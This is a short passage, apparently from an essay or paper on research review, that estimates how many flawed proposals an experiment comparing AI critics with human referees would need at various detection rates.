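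The missing experiment could be fairly small if AI critics are much better than human referees. Suppose human referees catch 30 per cent of the flawed designs, about the rate in the medical trials, and AI critics catch 60 per cent. To detect that difference with a power of 0.8, each group would need to review about 42 flawed proposals, with no proposal reviewed twice. If the AI critics caught 45 per cent, each group would need about 160. Comparing the groups separately on redundancy, circularity and untestable nulls would require that many reviews for each fault, plus reviews of sound proposals to count false alarms.
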